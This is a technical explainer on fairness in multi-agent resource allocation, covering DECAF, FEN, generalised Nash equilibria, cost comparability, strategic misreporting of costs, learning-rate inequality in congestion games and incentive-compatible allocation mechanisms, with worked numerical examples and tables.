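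Fading tallies work equally well for waiting hours. Warm starts help less, because the danger with waiting hours is that the learner gains by holding trucks. Starting every firm at 3 hours raises the fairness weight at which holding A becomes worthwhile on the first morning from 20 to about 35, but holding A is still worthwhile at larger weights.

### Separate estimates of benefit and fairness

DECAF comes in three versions. The joint version learns one value for each action, combining benefit and fairness in fixed proportions. The split version learns separate estimates of the agent's long-run benefit, U, and the long-run change in fairness, F. The central program then ranks actions by (1 − β)U + βF. The fair-only version takes U from an existing system and learns only F.

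Keeping the estimates apart lets the operator change β without retraining and see how much of each decision came from fairness. If the firms find that the system has been wasting their time, the operator can lower β the same day. GIFF also allows this, but it calculates immediate fairness gains instead of learning long-run ones.

In a game where ten agents collect resources and grow faster with each one, Kumar and Yeoh trained split models at a few values of β and ran them at other values. Three models covered nearly the whole range of trade-offs that separately trained models reached. The table shows one setting of each version from that game, chosen by a score that weights the total at 10 per cent and low variance at 90 per cent.

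| Method | Total benefit | Variance | Worst-off agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | 140 | 26.95 | 3.64 |
| Split | 108.1 | 1.28 | 8.86 |
| Fair-only | 85.5 | 5.17 | 5.09 |
| SOTO, generalised Gini version | 43.02 | 3.32 | 1.69 |
| FEN | 47.39 | 45.9 | 0.36 |

SOTO has a lower variance than the fair-only version, but its worst-off agent gets a third as much. The fair-only version probably performs worse because its benefit estimates come from a system that behaved differently and become less accurate as the fairness weight pushes the agents into unfamiliar situations.

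Separation makes a mistake reversible but doesn't prevent it. Kumar and Yeoh prove that, with perfect estimates and no planning ahead, a large enough β always selects the fairest allocation. If all tallies are equal and only one unit is available, that means giving it to nobody. The method also works for costs, and the same warning about large β applies.

### FEN: a controller that switches between selfish and fair behavior

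Jiang and Lu (2019), in *Learning Fairness in Multi-Agent Systems*, let every agent learn for itself. FEN gives agent i the reward

(ū / c) / (0.1 + |uᵢ/ū − 1|)

where uᵢ is the agent's average benefit per step so far, ū is the average over all agents, and c is the most an agent can get in one step. The reward rises with the group's average and falls as the agent moves away from it in either direction. Jiang and Lu prove that if all agents maximize it perfectly over an unlimited time, they use the resource fully and share it equally.

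An imperfect learner may stop well short of that. Suppose c is 1. If the group averages 0.2 per step and one agent gets 0.3, that agent's reward is 0.2/0.6, or 0.33. If every agent gets 0.05, its reward is 0.05/0.1, or 0.5. The agent earns a higher reward with a sixth of the benefit, so the learner may settle for equal but low benefits.

FEN addresses this with a hierarchy. Each agent has a controller that chooses among four sub-policies every 25 or 50 steps. One sub-policy learns only to maximize the agent's own benefit. The other three learn behaviors that differ from one another, such as staying away from the resource. The controller tends to choose the selfish sub-policy when the agent's benefit is below average and one of the others when it is above. Jiang and Lu tested whether the hierarchy matters by training a single policy on the same reward.

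| Game and measure | FEN | Same reward, no hierarchy | Selfish agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared job: time in use | 90% | 57% | 96% |
| Shared job: coefficient of variation | 0.17 | 0.22 | 1.57 |
| Growing agents: total collected | 830 | 251 | 791 |
| Growing agents: coefficient of variation | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.86 |
| Growing agents: worst-off agent | 79 | 23 | 1 |
| Factory: finished products | 48 | 15 | 19 |
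| Factory: coefficient of variation | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.38 |

In the game with growing agents, the versions with and without the hierarchy are equally fair by the coefficient of variation, but the luckiest agent without the hierarchy collected 26, a third of what the unluckiest agent collected with it. This is unusually direct evidence that a learner can reach equality by doing badly, and that a structural change can prevent this without changing the reward. The single policy also needed about 6,000 episodes to learn, compared with 300 for the hierarchy. Adding the hierarchy to agents trained on the worst-off agent's benefit raised use of the shared job from 47 to 62 per cent.

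However, FEN did badly in all four of Kumar and Yeoh's versions of such games that involve movement or a shared job. In these versions, a central program enforces limits on the resource, and FEN had to adapt to it. Zimmer and colleagues object that FEN assumes equal access to the resource, and that low variation between agents doesn't guarantee efficiency. FEN also requires each agent to know the group's average, although in the game with growing agents, estimates exchanged between neighbors worked about as well.

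For costs, a designer would have to invert the first part of the reward so that a lower average scores higher, but the inverted reward favors waste. At the dock, with c set to 1 hour, A's reward for waiting 2 hours while the others wait 4, 6 and 8 would be (1/5)/0.7 = 0.29. If A waited 5 hours and the others' waits stayed the same, its reward would rise to 0.75.

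## What if the agents pursue their own interests?

FEN's agents learn separately, but a designer sets their rewards, which rise with the group's average. A company or a driver usually cares only about its own cost. A controller can't train such agents to be fair, and if it proposes a fair plan, any agent that would do better by ignoring it will do so. The plan therefore has to be stable, meaning that no agent can gain by departing from it alone.

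### Many stable outcomes

A stable plan for agents that share a limited resource is called a generalised Nash equilibrium. In an ordinary Nash equilibrium, the other agents' choices affect how well an agent does. In the generalised version they also limit its options, because whatever one agent takes is unavailable to the rest.

The charging tutorial by Hall and colleagues has a two-vehicle example. Two identical vehicles share one unit of charge, and each wants all of it. The following cost for vehicle i reproduces the tutorial's results:

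Jᵢ = (1 − uᵢ)² + 0.2 uᵢ (u₁ + u₂)

Here uᵢ is the charge vehicle i takes. The first term is the penalty for falling short, and the second is the electricity bill, at a price that rises with total demand. When the vehicles together use the whole unit, taking slightly more charge lowers a vehicle's cost at a rate of 1.8 − 2.2uᵢ, so a vehicle benefits from taking more until it has 0.818.

Suppose vehicle 1 takes 0.7 and vehicle 2 takes 0.3. Vehicle 2 would like more, but none is left, and vehicle 1 would lose by giving any up. This split is stable, as is every split between (0.182, 0.818) and (0.818, 0.182). At the equal split, each vehicle has a cost of 0.35. At either end of the range, the costs are 0.20 and 0.71, which gives a Gini coefficient of 0.28 and a min-max ratio of 0.28. Most algorithms find just one of these equilibria, and which one depends on where they start.

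### Choosing among them

The conventional choice is the equilibrium at which all agents face the same shadow price, the rate at which an agent's cost falls as capacity increases. With identical vehicles, this equilibrium is (0.5, 0.5), where both shadow prices are 0.7. Many engineers call it fair because no agent faces a higher price than another.

Hall and colleagues propose choosing the fairness measure first and then picking the equilibrium that scores best on it. The program therefore has to search among the solutions of another problem. With two vehicles and one shared limit, it only has to search along a line. With several shared limits, the search is hard in general, but if the costs are quadratic and the limits are linear, the program can compute the set of equilibria in advance.

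In this example, restricting the choice to equilibria also prevents the controller from equalising the vehicles by withholding power. Every equilibrium uses the whole unit, since a vehicle would take any charge left over. But an equal split of the costs may not be stable. In a version where one vehicle wants 1.2 units and the other 0.8, favouring the worse-off vehicle equalises their costs only while the supply is below about 1.3 units. Above that, equality would require the first vehicle to buy more than it wants at the going price. Above about 1.54 units, the supply limit no longer binds and there is only one equilibrium.

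### Does a cost of 5 mean the same for two agents?

A five-hour wait may ruin a load of flowers but leave a load of gravel unharmed. Comparability is the extent to which one agent's cost can meaningfully be compared with another's. In *Welfare and Cost Aggregation for Multi-Agent Control*, Shilov, Elokda and colleagues (2025) give several reasons why comparability may be limited. Some costs are hard to measure, such as the harvest a farm loses for lack of water, and others are subjective, such as the value of an hour in traffic. Agents may also report their own costs and have reasons to distort them.

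Each level of comparability specifies which changes to the cost figures should not affect the decision. *Welfarist Control Design* (Hall, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sets out which rules meet this requirement at each level, given some basic conditions such as preferring any outcome that lowers everybody's cost.

| What the designer can compare | Changes that must not matter | Rule that passes |
|---|---|---|
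| Only who is worse off | Any common change that keeps the order | Make the largest cost as small as possible |
| Each agent's own gains, nothing between agents | A separate unit and zero point for each agent | Maximise the product of gains over a benchmark |
| Gains and losses between agents | A common unit, separate zero points | Minimise a weighted sum |
| Gains, losses and levels | A common unit and a common zero point | Mean cost plus a suitable inequality term |

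The tutorial's table of measures leaves out the Gini coefficient and the min-max ratio, but the same test applies to them. Both stay the same when all agents change units together, such as from hours to minutes, but they can change when agents use different units. Costs of (0.35, 0.35) have a Gini coefficient of 0, but if the first agent uses units a third as large, the costs become (1.05, 0.35) and the coefficient rises to 0.25.

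A common offset also changes both measures, as the 100 hours of driving did at the dock, and it can reverse a ranking:

| Costs | Gini coefficient | Min-max ratio |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 0.167 | 0.50 |
| (10, 16) | 0.115 | 0.63 |
| (11, 12), the first list plus 10 | 0.022 | 0.92 |
| (20, 26), the second list plus 10 | 0.065 | 0.77 |

Both measures favour (10, 16) before the shift and the other list after it. They therefore need a common unit and a meaningful zero, and no level in the first table provides both. Hours of waiting have such a zero, but a discomfort score usually doesn't. Jain's index also reverses its ranking of these lists, so the tutorial understates the index's requirements when it lists only a common unit and a common zero point. A common offset does no harm if an available outcome makes all costs exactly equal, because equal costs stay equal.

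The score from the previous section, mean × (1 + G), passes the last level because adding the same amount to every cost raises the score equally for every outcome, which leaves the ranking unchanged. *Welfarist Control Design* allows a weight between 0 and 1 on the Gini term.

### What an agent gains by overstating its cost

Suppose vehicle 1 triples its stated cost. The set of equilibria doesn't change, because tripling a vehicle's cost doesn't change which of its own options is cheapest. But the equilibrium with equal prices moves to the point where 3(1.8 − 2.2u₁) = 1.8 − 2.2u₂, or about (0.659, 0.341). The designer may want this shift if vehicle 1's need is in fact more urgent. Otherwise, vehicle 1 has just gained charge at vehicle 2's expense.

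| How the controller picks the equilibrium | Charge of vehicle 1 | True cost of vehicle 1 | True cost of vehicle 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any rule below, honest reports | 0.500 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Equal shadow prices | 0.659 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Lowest total cost | 0.700 | 0.23 | 0.55 |
| Lowest Gini coefficient or highest min-max ratio | 0.761 | 0.21 | 0.63 |
| Largest product of gains over not charging | 0.500 | 0.35 | 0.35 |

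The exaggeration brings the largest gain under the two equality measures. The controller makes the stated costs equal and records a Gini coefficient of 0 and a min-max ratio of 1, but the true values are 0.25 and 1/3. In general, if one of two agents overstates its cost by a factor a and the controller equalises the stated costs, the true min-max ratio is 1/a. An agent that learns by trial can come to exaggerate without any intention to deceive, because training pushes its reports up if higher reports bring more charge. If both vehicles triple their stated costs, they are back at (0.5, 0.5), and the reports no longer carry any information about need.

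Tripling a report doesn't change which outcome maximizes the product of gains, because it triples the product for every outcome. Other lies still work. If vehicle 1 claims to want 1.5 units instead of 1, the product rule gives it 0.54, compared with 0.73 under equal prices. In *The Limits of “Fairness” of the Variational Generalized Nash Equilibrium*, Hall, Dörfler and colleagues (2025) accordingly advise caution in calling equal prices fair when agents declare their own costs.

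Misreporting doesn't always show up as inequality, even when inequality is measured from the agents' true needs. *The Price of Strategyproofness in Fair Multi-Resource Allocation for Cloud Computing* (2026) gives an example in which two agents share two resources. At full speed, agent 1 would use all of the first resource and half of the second, while agent 2 would use 3/5 of the first and all of the second. A fair allocator runs them at 4/7 and 5/7 of full speed. If agent 1 claims to need 3/5 of the second resource, the allocator runs both at 5/8. Agent 1 gains, agent 2 loses, and agent 1 leaves a sixteenth of the second resource idle. The lie raises the min-max ratio of the true speeds from 0.8 to 1.

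### Agents that learn at different speeds

Inequality can also arise among agents that report nothing. In *Inequality in Congestion Games with Learning Agents*, Michailidis, Ghebreab and Santos (2026) simulated 200 commuters travelling to the same destination, half from each of two origins. In a congestion game, each route gets slower as more people use it. Each commuter estimates how long each route takes and updates the estimate after every trip. The learning rate sets how far one trip shifts the estimate.

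One of their networks is a simplified Amsterdam metro, before and after the North–South line opened and with a possible further link. The first two columns of figures are theirs and describe the equilibrium without learning. The last two can be derived from the first two if commuters from the same origin have equal costs.

| Network | Total travel cost | Gap between the origins' averages | Gini coefficient | Min-max ratio |
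|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the North–South line | 9,700 | 27.0 | 0.14 | 0.56 |
| With the line | 7,349 | 13.8 | 0.09 | 0.68 |
| With a West–Amstel link as well | 6,648 | 4.5 | 0.03 | 0.87 |

In theory, each extension makes travel both faster and fairer. When commuters learn, the result depends on who learns faster. Michailidis and colleagues held the average learning rate at 0.2 and varied the ratio of the two origins' rates from 5:1 to 1:5, with 40 runs of 10,000 steps for each setting. With the North–South line, total travel time still settled at its equilibrium level, but when commuters from the east learned faster, those from the west had longer journeys than the equilibrium predicts. With the further link, some ratios left both total travel time and the gap between the origins above their predicted levels. In a smaller road network, faster learners also kept shorter travel times,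 although overall efficiency hardly changed.

The learning rate represents money, time and information. The evidence for that link is weaker than the simulation results, because the studies behind it find that wealthier people explore more, whereas the simulated commuters all explore equally and differ only in how fast they update. Michailidis and colleagues suggest helping slower groups with real-time travel information, targeted communication and phased openings, but they didn't simulate any of these.

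### Less delay, shared less evenly

In the airspace study by Im and colleagues, the sectors mostly try to reduce their own overload. They choose their departure delays in turn, and none may choose delays that overload a sector at a time when that sector was within capacity. The sectors removed about 71 per cent of the overload when they ignored each other, and about 99 per cent when each gave the others' overload a weight of one millionth. So small a weight only affects a sector's choice between options that are equally good for that sector, so it never makes a sector accept more overload of its own.

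No sector's objective penalizes delay, so the extra step described earlier could cut the total delay, but it raised the Gini coefficient of the sectors' average delays from about 0.58 to 0.74. The published shares of flights at each length of delay imply that the coefficient over individual flights rose even more, from about 0.50 to 0.89. Most of that rise comes from the increase in flights with no delay, from 38 to 84 per cent of the total, because the coefficient can't be lower than their share.

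The rise is poor evidence that anyone lost out. The share of flights delayed by 30 minutes fell from 32 to 3 per cent, and at every length from 5 to 30 minutes, fewer flights waited that long or longer. If the flights are sorted by delay before and after, no position in the ranking gets worse. Individual flights may still have moved to a worse position, but we can't tell which ones from the averages. The new schedule may also be less stable, since Im and colleagues can't guarantee that it is still an equilibrium after the extra step.

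### Prices, caps and turns

Besides choosing among equilibria, a controller can change what the agents pay or what they may take. In the charging game, suppose the vehicles actually pay the shadow price on top of their other costs. With honest reports, the price is 0.70 and vehicle 1's total cost is 0.70. If vehicle 1 triples its stated cost, the price rises to 1.05 and its total cost to 0.94, so exaggerating no longer helps it. If it instead states a third of its true cost, it gets only 0.341 units, but the price halves to 0.35 and its total cost falls to 0.62, so it gains by understating. This incentive shrinks when many vehicles share the supply, because one report hardly changes the price.

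A better payment rule makes the winner's payment independent of its own report. *Efficiency, Feasibility, and Incentive-Awareness in Constrained Online Resource Allocation* (2025) describes such a rule for a single item. The planner takes each agent's stated value, subtracts the cost of the resources the agent would use, and gives the item to the agent with the highest result. The winner pays its own resource cost plus the highest result among the other agents. If two agents value the item at 5 and 3 and each would use resources costing 1, the first wins and pays 1 + 2 = 3. The second could win by claiming 6, but it would pay 5 for something worth 3 to it. The rule guarantees that agents that care only about the current round can't gain by misreporting. An agent that plans ahead may still gain if its reports affect later prices.

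Payments are often not an option, as when a charity hands out medical supplies. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the non-profit GetUsPPE received more than 7,000 requests for protective equipment within three weeks and had to rely on what hospitals said they needed. *Incentive Compatible Mechanisms for Sequential Fair Resource Allocation with Private Demands* (Salamat, Sinclair and Iravani, 2026) models a planner that visits agents one after another with a limited stock. Each agent gains from every unit up to its true need and loses from any excess. If the planner gives everyone half of what they ask for, an agent that needs 0.4 asks for 0.8. If the planner gives everyone what they ask for up to a cap, a false report never helps. An agent that needs less than the cap gets exactly what it needs by reporting truthfully, and one that needs more gets the cap anyway.

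Salamat and colleagues prove that every truthful rule without chance or payments works like a menu, in which the planner fixes the available amounts and each agent gets the one it likes best. Their planner tries to maximize the smallest share of need met, which is close to max-min fairness. With two agents, a cap is the best truthful rule if excess supplies do the first agent little harm, but otherwise it may not be. In their simulations, requiring truthful rules did much less damage than failing to account for false reports. That failure did the most damage when supply was neither very scarce nor plentiful.

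A cap of 0.5 per vehicle would also make (0.5, 0.5) the only equilibrium of the charging game, whatever costs the vehicles report. But if vehicle 2 wanted only 0.3, the cap would leave 0.2 unused.

*Emergence of Fair Leaders via Mediators in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* adds a learning program, the mediator, that chooses which agent leads at each stage. In one of the paper's games, the leader decides which item the group collects. One kind of item gives the leader 5 points and its follower 1, and another gives both 4. A selfish leader that expects to lead only once takes the 5. The mediator chooses future leaders based on what each agent has earned, so a leader that shares can expect to lead again. This incentive disappears near the end of a game, so the mediator can also threaten to move points from one agent to another after the last stage.

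Over five training runs per method, this mediator brought the worst-off agent's return to the best possible level in one matrix game and close to it in another. Taking turns by a fixed rule did less well, and letting the agents vote on a leader gave erratic results. The method assumes that leading is an advantage and that followers respond only to the current leader's choice, without planning ahead.
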